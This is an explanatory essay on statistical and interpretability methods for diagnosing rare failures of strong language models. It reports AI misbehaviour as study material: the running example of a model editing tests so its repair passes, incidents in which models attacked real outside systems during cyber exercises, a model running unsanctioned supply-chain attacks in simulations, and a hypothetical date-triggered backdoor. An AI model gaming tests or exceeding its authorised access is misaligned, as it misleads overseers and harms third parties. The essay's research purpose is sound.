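# Studying the causes of failures that stronger AI models rarely produce

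## Why is a rare failure hard to explain?

Failure analysis is the work of finding out why a system that usually works sometimes fails. Large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to make mistakes often, so researchers had many to study. Newer models get most of the same tasks right. Their remaining mistakes are few and often occur in unusual circumstances, so a researcher trying to explain one has little to compare it with.

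Suppose two models must each repair a faulty program without editing the tests that check the repair. The weaker model edits the tests anyway in 10% of its attempts, and the stronger one does so in 0.1%. In 1,000 attempts each, the weaker model would produce about 100 cases to study. The stronger one would produce one on average, and more than a third of the time it would produce none. Getting 100 cases from the stronger model would take about 100,000 attempts, which is feasible if each takes seconds but impractical if each takes a day.

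A run is one attempt by a model at one input, from the prompt (the text the model receives) to the final output. A failure is a run whose outcome breaks a stated criterion, in this case the ban on editing tests. The failure rate is the probability that a run fails, for a stated model and a stated distribution of inputs (which inputs occur and how often). The rate means little without the distribution. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that developers often pick test prompts because they are difficult or adversarial, and that failure rates on such prompts are a poor guide to ordinary use. A residual failure is one that a stronger model still produces on tasks it almost always handles correctly, as when the stronger model here edited a single test file.

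### Rare failures at scale

A model's developer can't ignore a failure rate of one in a million, though someone who uses the model a few times a day can. BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reports that ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025. At one failure per million prompts, that is 2,500 failures a day. Use has grown since then. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports 1.2 billion active users, up 200 million in two months.

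A test of ordinary size would almost certainly miss a rare failure. Typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, 1,000 runs have about a 0.1% chance of containing at least one failure, while a million runs have a 63% chance. OpenAI tests on a larger scale by taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and having a candidate model write a new one. Even this method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

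A low failure rate doesn't necessarily stay low. *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) traces failures to a lack of either reliability or robustness. In engineering, reliability usually refers to performance under expected conditions, and robustness to performance when conditions change. A failure rate of 0.1% on today's inputs measures only reliability. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes an extreme hypothetical model that behaves exactly as its developers want until its input convinces it that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Any count of failures before that date would be near zero, but someone who knew why the model could fail would have had a warning.

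### How often, on which inputs, and why

How often a model fails, which inputs it fails on, and why it fails are separate questions, but people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The first two come apart with a little arithmetic. Let p(x) be the probability that a run on the particular input x fails. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability of a query, and one way they estimate it is to run the same query many times and count the share of outputs that show the behaviour. The failure rate is then the average of p(x) over the distribution of inputs D:

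failure rate = E<sub>x∼D</sub>[p(x)]

The stronger model's 0.1% failure rate is an average across programs. The model might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of editing the tests on every program it receives, or it might edit them every time on one program in a thousand and never on the rest. These two cases call for different investigations. Jones and colleagues found that, in practice, much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to cause the failure.

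A real investigation shows how far apart the three answers can be. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. As to how often this happened, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, the records of runs, and found no further cases of similar severity. As to where, all four incidents came from exercises that one outside partner had built. And when Anthropic constructed an imitation of such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. A behaviour almost absent from the whole record was the usual outcome in one setting. (The scan took in many tests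 that had nothing to do with hacking, so the low count partly reflects how seldom the setting arose.)

The failure was only partly explained. The Mythos 5 transcript showed a habit of explaining away signs that the target was real, and Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of that habit without finding a single root cause. Adding more training environments aimed at good conduct reduced the habit on a separate test, which is useful but doesn't show what caused it.

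Explaining why a failure happens involves identifying both a cause and a mechanism. A cause is something that would change the probability of failure if it were changed while everything else stayed the same. A mechanism is the series of steps, in the model's internal computation or its written reasoning, through which a cause produces a failure. In the programming example, a vague instruction might be a cause, in which case rewriting it would make the model leave the tests unchanged more often. The mechanism might be that the model takes "make the tests pass" as its goal, finds that its repair does not pass, and then changes the tests.

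A sign that predicts failure may not cause it. *Where RL Breaks* (2026), a study of models in reinforcement learning (training by reward), looked for short phrases that distinguish failing runs from successful ones. For a small model on school mathematics problems, phrases of self-correction such as "Let's recheck" appeared in about 7% of runs late in training. Those runs succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. These percentages alone don't show whether rechecking causes the failure or whether the model starts to recheck after the solution has already gone wrong, in which case deleting the phrase would not help.

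### Two ways of being stronger

A stronger model here means one that fails less often on the task being studied. It may fail less because it is more capable or because it has had further training, for example in following rules and declining harmful requests, and these two changes may remove different failures. A model that is better at programming has less reason to edit the tests, because it can fix the program. A model with more training in obeying instructions may leave the tests alone even when it cannot fix the program.

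*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives a simple example of how the failures that remain can differ between models with different training. It tests small, now old models on questions with numeric answers. One was a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Under the most predictable sampling setting, nearly all of its failures were extra text around the answer. Qwen2.5-3B, which had instruction training, always kept to the format, and all its failures were wrong numbers. The models also come from different families, so the difference can't be attributed to instruction training alone.

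A more capable model can misbehave more often than its predecessors, which makes it the weaker model on the tasks where it does. In OpenAI's pre-release tests on simulated coding work, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned (further from the intended behaviour) than the older GPT-5.4 in most categories. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

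### Tools for finding causes

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the model again. Researchers rewrite one sentence of the prompt, keep the rest the same, and run both versions many times, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and a single run is weak evidence. If telling the model more plainly not to edit tests lowers the failure rate, the old wording was a cause. In a long task, researchers can cut the transcript at a chosen point, edit what the model has just seen, and let it continue from there.

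Reading the model's written reasoning is quicker. Many models write out intermediate thoughts before they act, often including a reason for the action. Anthropic used this as its primary method, and at first it misled the company. Because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation, Anthropic initially reported that they had attacked real targets in the belief that those were part of the exercise. It later edited the Mythos 5 transcript just before the model committed to uploading malicious software to a public site, adding signs that the site was real. The share of continuations that said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that took the harmful action stayed near 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from taking that action. The model's stated belief evidently did not govern its action in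 the way the text implied. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because it says researchers have the most practice interpreting them.

With the remaining tools, researchers look inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A feature is either one of these numbers (a unit) or a fixed weighted combination of many of them (a direction) whose value rises when a particular concept is present. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) describes features as often being low-dimensional subspaces, or a few such directions together. In the programming example, a researcher might look for a direction whose value rises whenever the model is handling a file it must not touch.

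Researchers can find features in several ways. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) mentions sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to break dense activations into separate, interpretable parts. One of Anthropic's tools measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in a large body of text. With such tools, an inspector of Hilton's imaginary 2032 model might find three neurons, one that checks the president's name and two that check other details, and see that the bad behaviour follows if all three fire at once. The inspector would then have found the danger without having to write a newspaper article convincing enough to trigger it.

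A feature can be present and still make no difference to the outcome. Researchers test whether a feature matters by patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run with one from another run. They take two inputs that are as alike as possible, one on which the model fails and one on which it succeeds, and record the activations from the success. Then they repeat the failing run, but overwrite the activation at one layer and token with the recorded one and let the rest of the computation proceed. If the probability of the failing output drops sharply, the failure depended on something in the replaced activation. If the probability hardly changes, they try another layer or token.

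The replaced piece can be a whole layer's state or something much smaller. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) applies the approach to attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists things researchers have located by patching, including the route by which models pass numbers from early to late layers during arithmetic and the place where one model represents whether a statement is true.

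These problems are tidy, and anyone can write hundreds of matching prompt pairs for them. With a rare failure, the researcher has one failing run and has to construct a matching run that succeeds. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* stresses that patching results depend on the choice of prompt pair, on how much of the network one replaces at a time and on how one measures the change. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* adds that patching a subspace can produce misleading interpretations, especially when a model is recalling facts.

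### What stands in the way

Rare failures are hard to explain for four reasons, whatever method researchers use. First, one failure in 1,000 runs is compatible with a wide range of failure rates and many possible causes. Second, some runs are recorded as failures only because the answer key was wrong or the grader misread the output. Third, researchers who examine only failed runs can't tell whether a trait those runs share is just as common in successful ones. Fourth, researchers can study the weaker model's 100 failures instead, but those may have causes that the stronger model no longer shares.

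Findings about a weaker model's failures may not apply to a stronger model. *Where RL Breaks* found that the phrases that predicted failure differed between models. For the small model on school mathematics, they were phrases of self-correction, such as "Let's recheck". For stronger models on a broader set of problems, they named particular operations, such as reducing a matrix or applying Coulomb's law. A researcher who relied on the small model's phrases would have watched for the wrong ones in the stronger models. Because the problems changed along with the models, the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the models' strength.

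## How much can a handful of failures show?

Suppose the stronger model from the programming example edits the tests in ten of 10,000 runs. Its true failure rate is 0.1%, but the researcher doesn't know this and has only the ten failures as evidence. Ten failures might be enough to estimate how often the model fails, but far too few to show which of thousands of internal features is responsible.

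### The range around a small count

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments. For ten failures in 10,000 runs, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the true failure rate could be half the observed 0.1% or nearly double it. If the true rate were at the lower end, ten or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, ten or fewer would be equally rare.

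The relative width of a confidence interval for a failure rate depends almost entirely on the number of failures. One failure in 1,000 runs and 100 failures in 100,000 runs both give an observed rate of 0.1%. With one failure, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.003% to 0.56%, so its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end. With 100 failures, it runs from 0.08% to 0.12%.

Many evaluation reports use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a symmetrical bell curve. Small counts of failures don't follow one, because they can't fall below zero but can rise well above their average. The standard error is also calculated from the same count, so a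 count that is low by chance makes the interval too narrow. For ten failures in 10,000 runs, the formula gives 0.04% to 0.16%, which is too low at both ends. For one failure in 1,000, the lower end is negative. For no failures, both ends are zero, which would mean the true rate is known exactly.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked 95% intervals on simulated tests. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few were close to either end. The simple interval does much worse when failures are rare. With a true failure rate of 0.1% and 1,000 runs, it contains the true rate only about 63% of the time, because it shrinks to the single point zero whenever no run fails.

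Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than it needs to be. They prefer either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts from the assumption that all rates are equally likely. For ten failures in 10,000 runs, the choice hardly matters, because all three intervals run from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

If a model doesn't fail in n runs, researchers can still put an upper limit on its failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1−p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After a thousand runs without a failure, researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million such runs.

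### Did the change help?

The researcher now rewrites the instruction to say more plainly that the tests must not be changed, makes another 10,000 runs, and sees three failures instead of ten. If the new wording made no difference, each of the 13 failures was equally likely to occur under either wording, like a coin toss landing heads or tails. Of the 8,192 possible sequences of 13 tosses, 756 split at least as unevenly as ten to three. The two-sided p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large in either direction if the wording doesn't matter, is therefore about 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A split of eleven to two would have given 0.02.

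The p-value alone doesn't show how little the researcher has learned. An exact 95% interval for the ratio between the two failure rates runs from 0.86 to about 19, so the old wording might be slightly better than the new one, or it might cause nearly all of the failures.

Researchers can find out before an experiment whether it is large enough, by calculating its power: the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of runs needed in each condition, at 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, is

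n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5% takes about 430 runs per condition, while detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000. Both comparisons involve almost the same number of failures, roughly 45 in one condition and half as many in the other. Detecting a halving takes about the same number of failures whatever the model's failure rate, so a model that fails a hundredth as often needs about a hundred times as many runs.

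Larger effects take far fewer runs to detect. If the new wording stopped all the failures, six failures under the old wording and none under the new would be enough to detect the effect (p = 0.03), and about 7,900 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of seeing at least six under the old wording. A researcher with only a handful of failures can therefore confirm a cause that accounts for nearly all of them, but not one that contributes to half.

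*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends doing such calculations before an evaluation, running both conditions on the same questions, and analysing the differences question by question. Pairing the scores this way halves the variance of the estimated difference if the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. When failures are rare, pairing removes much of the noise if the same few programs cause trouble under both wordings, but almost none if failures occur at random across programs.

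### Running the same prompt again

All of these formulas assume that the runs are independent, but researchers often have a limited number of prompts and run each one many times. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 100 programs with 100 runs each, and the model edits the tests every time on one program in a thousand and never on the rest. A sample of 100 programs has about a 10% chance of including one on which the model edits the tests. About nine times in ten, then, the researcher sees no failures in 10,000 runs, applies the rule of three, and concludes that the rate is below 0.03%, when it is 0.1%. The rest of the time, the researcher sees at least 100 failures and concludes that the rate is 1% or more. For a claim about programs in general, the sample size is 100, so if the researcher sees no failures, the rule of three shows only that the model probably fails every time on less than 3%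 of programs.

Miller's formula makes the limit explicit. If a researcher tests n independently chosen prompts with K runs each, the variance of the estimated rate is

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

where x is a prompt's own probability of failure, so that Var(x) measures how much prompts differ, and σ² is the random variation between runs of the same prompt. Adding runs shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where the difficulty of questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third and four answers cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

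Different questions can also overlap in what they test. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for questions sharing a passage, the standard error of one Anthropic model's score was three times as large as under the simple formula, so the whole test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction is unreliable in small samples, and they favour a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups of questions differ.

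If the model edits the tests in half of its runs on one program, comparing a hundred runs with a particular sentence to a hundred without it can still show whether the sentence matters for that program. The comparison provides almost no evidence about other programs.

### Searching thousands of features

A researcher who looks inside the network has far more possible explanations than cases. One public sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, breaks the activations of a single layer into 24,576 features. Suppose the researcher searches these for a feature that perfectly separates five failures from five successes, with a value that is either higher in every failure than in any success or lower in every failure than in any success.

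Suppose a feature has nothing to do with failing and has a different value in each of the ten runs. If the runs are ranked by that value, the five failures are equally likely to occupy any five of the ten places. There are 252 ways to choose those places, and two of them separate the failures perfectly, with all five at the top or all five at the bottom. An irrelevant feature therefore has a 2/252 chance, about 0.8%, of appearing to explain the failures perfectly. Among 24,576 such features, about 195 will do so on average.

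| Failures | Successes | Ways to place the failures | Perfect separators expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 195 |
| 10 | 10 | 184,756 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 53,130 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 50 | 3,478,761 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 49 |

Many real features are zero on most runs, and the resulting ties make perfect separation rarer than this calculation suggests. Some features also rise and fall together, which doesn't change the average number of chance separators but makes the actual number less predictable. Researchers usually search more than one layer, which adds more features. GPT-2 small has twelve such dictionaries with 294,912 features in total, which would produce about 2,300 chance separators for five failures and five successes, and about three for ten and ten.

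A model that rarely fails produces many successes to compare with its failures. As the lower rows of the table show, comparing five failures with 50 successes instead of five almost eliminates perfect separation by chance. But the successes must come from similar inputs. If the model failed on long programs and succeeded on short ones, any feature that tracks length would separate the runs, even if length had nothing to do with editing tests. And no realistic number of successes makes up for having only one failure. Even with a thousand successes, about 49 irrelevant features would have their highest or lowest value on the failed run.

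In 2009, researchers demonstrated this danger by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. Activity in some areas of its brain appeared to track the emotions shown, because the researchers had tested a great many areas without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, various directions in the model's activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05.

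### What the safeguards cost

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold for significance by the number of tests. With 24,576 features, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.000002. But in a test that uses only the ranking of the values, a feature that perfectly separates five failures from five successes has a p-value of 0.008, so not even the true cause could pass. Passing would take at least twelve of each, or five failures and 39 successes. Tests that also use the size of the values can reach smaller p-values, but they make assumptions about how the values are distributed, and five cases are too few to check them.

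A second safeguard is to look for a distinguishing feature in one set of failures and test it on another. An irrelevant feature chosen from the first five failures and five successes has a 1 in 252 chance of separating a fresh set of the same size in the same direction. The researcher has to commit to one feature, because if all 195 features that separated the first set by chance are tested, about 0.8 of them will pass on average. At a failure rate of 0.1%, collecting the five additional failures takes about 5,000 runs.

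Researchers can also choose the feature before looking at any of the failures. This approach needs the fewest cases because it involves only one test, so perfect separation of four failures from four successes gives p = 0.03. But the idea has to come from somewhere else, such as a weaker model's plentiful failures, which is one sound reason to study them. Researchers can then test the idea on the stronger model's few failures, and it doesn't matter if most such ideas turn out to be wrong.

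Correcting for multiple tests guards only against differences that arise by chance. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, for example, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences in which one person hands something to another, and the model had to name the recipient. It failed 61 times. After a correction similar to Bonferroni's, 146 of the 24,576 features still differed significantly between failures and successes. The strongest averaged 10.3 in the failures and 0.2 in the successes, and its automatically generated label referred to cryptographic keys.

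The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences whose object was "the keys", but further tests didn't support the explanation that it was confusing door keys with encryption keys. When the researchers removed the feature's contribution from the activations, the number of correct answers on those 45 sentences fell from three to two. When they compared five randomly generated sets of sentences, the feature ranked first in only one, although the model failed on 75% to 93% of the sentences with "the keys" in every set.

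The 61 failures were enough to identify a troublesome phrase, but not the mechanism behind it. That phrase accounted for 42 of the failures, which made them closer to a single observation than to 42 separate ones. The remaining 255 sentences had 19 failures, and only five features passed the correction.

As a further check, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, which requires no extra failures. If the method finds equally strong features there, its findings don't reflect anything the model learned. Better corrections may also be possible. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in the field, lists tests for screening thousands of neurons among the contributions statisticians could still make.

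### Unstable circuits

A mechanism usually involves many parts of a network, so researchers also look for circuits, sets of internal connections that together produce a behaviour. They score each connection by how much the output changes when they patch it, average the scores over many inputs, and keep the connections that score highest. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) examines how much the resulting circuit depends on which inputs are sampled.

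In GPT-2 small, the score of a typical connection varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its average. Exact scores take a lot of compute, so researchers generally use fast approximations. With one common approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. For those connections, averaging over five failures would leave a standard error of at least 45% of the average, so many would be included in the circuit or left out by chance.

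Méloux and colleagues then measured how much whole circuits change. They drew 100 new samples from each set of inputs, with replacement, and searched for the circuit again each time. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in either. This overlap averaged 0.56 across three small models and three simple language tasks, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Changing the method sometimes changed the circuit even more. On one task, a different way of combining the scores produced a circuit whose overlap with the most typical one was only 0.09.

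Circuits in Llama-3.2-1B, the larger of the two architectures tested, were less stable than those in GPT-2 small. Two small models are thin evidence about today's models, but if the trend holds, stable circuits will be harder to find in stronger ones. Researchers could also use a program to generate as many examples of these tasks as they wanted. With only five failures, a sample of five drawn with replacement contains 3.4 different failures on average, so resampling would reveal the instability but not reduce it.

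Patching a single failure gives a definite answer for that failure and the successful run chosen for comparison, because researchers can repeat the computation exactly. That answer may not hold for the next failure.

### How many causes remain unseen?

Even if the researcher explains all ten failures, the eleventh may have a new cause. According to the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next failure has a new cause is approximately the number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the number of failures. Alan Turing devised the estimate during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

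Suppose that four of the ten failures came from a vague instruction, three from a faulty test runner, and three from causes that each appeared once. The estimate is then 3/10, or 30%. This works because, if the ten failures had arrived in a random order, the last one would have had a new cause only if no other failure shared its cause, which is true of three of the ten.

*Forking* (2026), a study of how models memorise repeated text, states the exact version, which needs one more observation. Let each cause y account for a share p<sub>y</sub> of all failures. After F failures, the expected probability that the next one has a new cause is the sum of p<sub>y</sub>(1−p<sub>y</sub>)<sup>F</sup> over all causes. This equals the expected number of causes seen exactly once among F+1 failures, divided by F+1. The researcher doesn't need to know how many causes exist or how common each one is.

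The estimate is still rough when the sample is small. *STADS* (2018), which brought the method from ecology into software testing, cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n. For ten failures, that guarantees only that the typical error is below 32 percentage points, so an estimate of 30% rules out very little. For 100 failures, the limit is 10 points. Extreme results are also easy to misread. If five failures all have the same cause, the estimate is zero. But the first failure identified the cause, so only the other four tested whether it was common. Four matches out of four are compatible with other causes producing up to 53% of failures.

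Software testers also apply the method when nothing has failed. They sort the runs by type of behaviour and treat an error as a type they haven't seen yet. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimated chance of seeing a new type is then an upper bound on the chance of an error. The bound can be loose. If 20 kinds of repair each appeared only once in 1,000 clean runs, the bound would be 2%, compared with 0.3% from the rule of three.

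Recent work on AI agents suggests that unusual causes can make up a large share of failures. Shaked and Nagisetty (2026), in *OmicsBench*, tested 12 models on long bioinformatics tasks. A language model described how each failed attempt went wrong, and a clustering program grouped similar descriptions. Twelve of the clusters, covering 42% of the failed attempts, contained recognisable mistakes, such as writing an answer from memory without opening the data. Shaked and Nagisetty attribute most of the other 58% to one-off causes too rare to form a cluster.

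Some of the failures counted as "one-off" may share a mechanism with dozens of others. About 12% of the failed attempts belonged to three further clusters that the researchers set aside, mostly because tools had broken down, which leaves about 46% outside any cluster. The clustering program required at least 60 attempts per cluster, so a mechanism could have occurred 50 times and still have gone ungrouped among the roughly 4,300 failed attempts, a total estimated from the size of the three discarded clusters. Each subtask had at most 42 attempts, three by each of 14 combinations of a model and the software that ran it, so a mechanism confined to one subtask could never have formed a cluster, even if it explained every failure there.

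The common patterns left 46% of the failures unexplained. That figure is not a count of causes seen once, so it doesn't belong in the Good–Turing formula. These agents failed often, and the share of unusual causes is probably higher for a model that rarely fails, because developers tend to fix common problems first.

### The price of the next cause

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, propose a formula for how quickly new kinds of failure appear. They assume that within one fixed application, such as contract review, the number of kinds seen after T failures is at most A + σ ln T until every kind has been seen, where A and σ are constants that depend on the application. If the number seen stays close to that limit, each additional kind multiplies the number of failures needed by e<sup>1/σ</sup>. With their suggested value of 1.85 for σ, finding five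 more kinds takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. At that rate, the researcher with ten failures from 10,000 runs would need about 150,000 runs in total to find five more kinds, and about 2.2 million to find ten more.

These numbers rest on a single data point, a catalogue that sorted some 10,000 failures into 17 categories. The value of 1.85 comes from fitting the curve to that point with A set to zero, but one point can't determine a curve's shape. Arbuzov and colleagues also discuss Heaps' law, under which the number of kinds grows as a power of the number of failures. Fitted to the same point, Heaps' law implies that finding five more kinds takes only 2.3 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes 4.5 times as many.

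Deciding between such laws requires counting how many kinds of failure appear in samples of different sizes. In May 2026, Arbuzov and colleagues knew of no published curve of these counts for language models. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) provided one in October, covering 3,211 failed runs by teams of AI agents, sorted under 26 detailed labels.

| Failed runs sampled | Labels found, on average | New labels per unit of ln T since the previous row |
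|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.0 | – |
| 200 | 23.9 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 24.8 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 25.8 | 0.7 |
| 3,211 | 26 | 0.4 |

The formula fits this data poorly. With σ at 1.85 and A at zero, it gives about seven labels after 50 failures, but the actual number was 21. A larger A would fix the starting point but not the shape of the curve. Under the logarithmic law, the last column would stay constant, but it falls from 2.1 to 0.4. The first labels took fewer failures to find than the formula implies, and the last ones took more. Starting from 50 failures, the formula predicts five more labels by about 750 failures, but some samples of 2,000 were still missing one. Heaps' law fits no better, because under it the last column would rise.

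Some of the flattening comes from the method, because the samples were all drawn from the same 3,211 runs and could never contain a 27th label. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of labels that occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next failed run would need a new label. A label that occurred once would be missing from 38% of samples of 2,000 runs, and those samples lacked only 0.2 labels on average, so probably no more than one label occurred once. That puts the chance of needing a new label at around 1 in 3,000, or lower.

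The list of labels was nearly complete, yet 46% of OmicsBench failures fitted no cluster. The tasks differ, but so does how finely the failures were sorted. Labels such as "sycophancy" or "poor information sharing" describe what went wrong, and each can cover many different causes. Fifty failures may be enough to learn most of the ways a system goes wrong and still leave largely unknown what changes would have prevented them.

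Grading mistakes also distort the estimate. A run wrongly marked as a failure seldom resembles any other, so it tends to count as a cause seen once. If two of the three causes seen once among the researcher's ten failures were grading errors, removing them would leave one such cause among eight failures, and the estimated chance that the next failure has a new cause would fall from 30% to 12.5%.

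## Are the recorded failures real?

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows exactly which ten runs failed. In an actual test, a person or a program has to decide which runs failed, and both make mistakes. An answer key may be wrong, a test may reject a correct repair, or a grader may misread the output. Such errors hardly matter when a model fails often, but they can outnumber the real failures when it rarely fails.

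Let f be the true failure rate and e the false-flag rate, the share of correct runs that the grader records as failures. If the grader catches every real failure, the real share of recorded failures is

f / (f + (1 − f)e)

Suppose the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of correct runs. In 10,000 runs, the weaker model from the programming example fails 1,000 times, and the grader wrongly flags 45 of the 9,000 correct runs, so about 96% of the recorded failures are real. The stronger model fails ten times in 10,000 runs, and the grader wrongly flags about 50 correct runs, so only about 17% of the recorded failures are real. A researcher who looked for the causes of those 60 recorded failures would mostly find errors in the answer keys.

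The table gives the real share for other combinations.

| True failure rate | 0.05% of correct runs flagged | 0.5% flagged | 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.6% | 96% | 69% |
| 1% | 95% | 67% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 17% | 2% |

If failures are rare and the grader wrongly flags correct runs at the same rate as the model fails, about half of the recorded failures are real. For 90% of the stronger model's recorded failures to be real, the grader could wrongly flag only about one correct run in 9,000.

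A wrong answer key causes every correct answer to that question to be recorded as a failure. After 100 runs, the question looks like the model's most consistent weakness, whereas a grader's occasional errors are spread over many inputs. Researchers should therefore check the answer key first when a strong model fails the same question every time.

### Benchmarks that models had almost solved

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 15 older benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that many people regarded as solved. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the benchmarks and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One school mathematics problem, for example, contradicted itself by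 giving the number of cattle stalls first as ten and later as twenty.

The table covers the 14 text benchmarks. The last column is an average over the 24 models tested.

| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Removed or corrected | Recorded errors due to the benchmark | Real errors left per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 109 | 9 | 93% | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 72 | 91% | 2.3 |
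| SingleOp (arithmetic) | 159 | 9 | 90% | 0.3 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 174 | 6 | 89% | 0.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 90 | 82% | 9.9 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 300 | 30 | 77% | 4.3 |
| DROP (reading) | 250 | 47 | 77% | 6.6 |
| TabFact (tables) | 200 | 30 | 75% | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 48% | 5.2 |
| Object counting | 200 | 9 | 24% | 4.8 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 10% | 15.0 |
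| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 5% | 19.5 |
| Logical deduction | 200 | 0 | 0% | 2.4 |
| Navigate (following directions) | 200 | 0 | 0% | 5.9 |

On eight of the 14 benchmarks, faults in the benchmark itself caused most of the recorded errors. On the high-school mathematics questions, such faults caused only 5% of them, but that share is low only because most of the models still made many real errors. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, made one real error on these questions, while the much weaker Mistral Small made 62. If both models also missed the two bad questions, those questions would account for 3% of Mistral Small's recorded errors and two thirds of o1's.

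Two of the real errors were each enough to suggest a pattern, and generated questions then produced many more examples. One led Vendrow and colleagues to write more questions asking which of two events happened second, and three models named the first event in over 85% of them. In the other, a Claude model rounded up the result of a division that had come out exact. It did so 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

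The counts of bad questions are lower bounds. If every model gave the same wrong answer as the key, nobody inspected the question.

### Harder tests, more bad keys

Models fail more often on hard benchmarks, which should make a larger share of their recorded failures real. But hard questions are also difficult to check, and benchmark makers often keep only the questions on which current models are marked wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and models are marked wrong on all of these but on only 20% of the rest. About 21% of the questions that the makers keep will then have a wrong answer key.

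Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, was built this way. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit of 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions by the research organisation FutureHouse. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. The exam's makers later reviewed a similar subset and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%.

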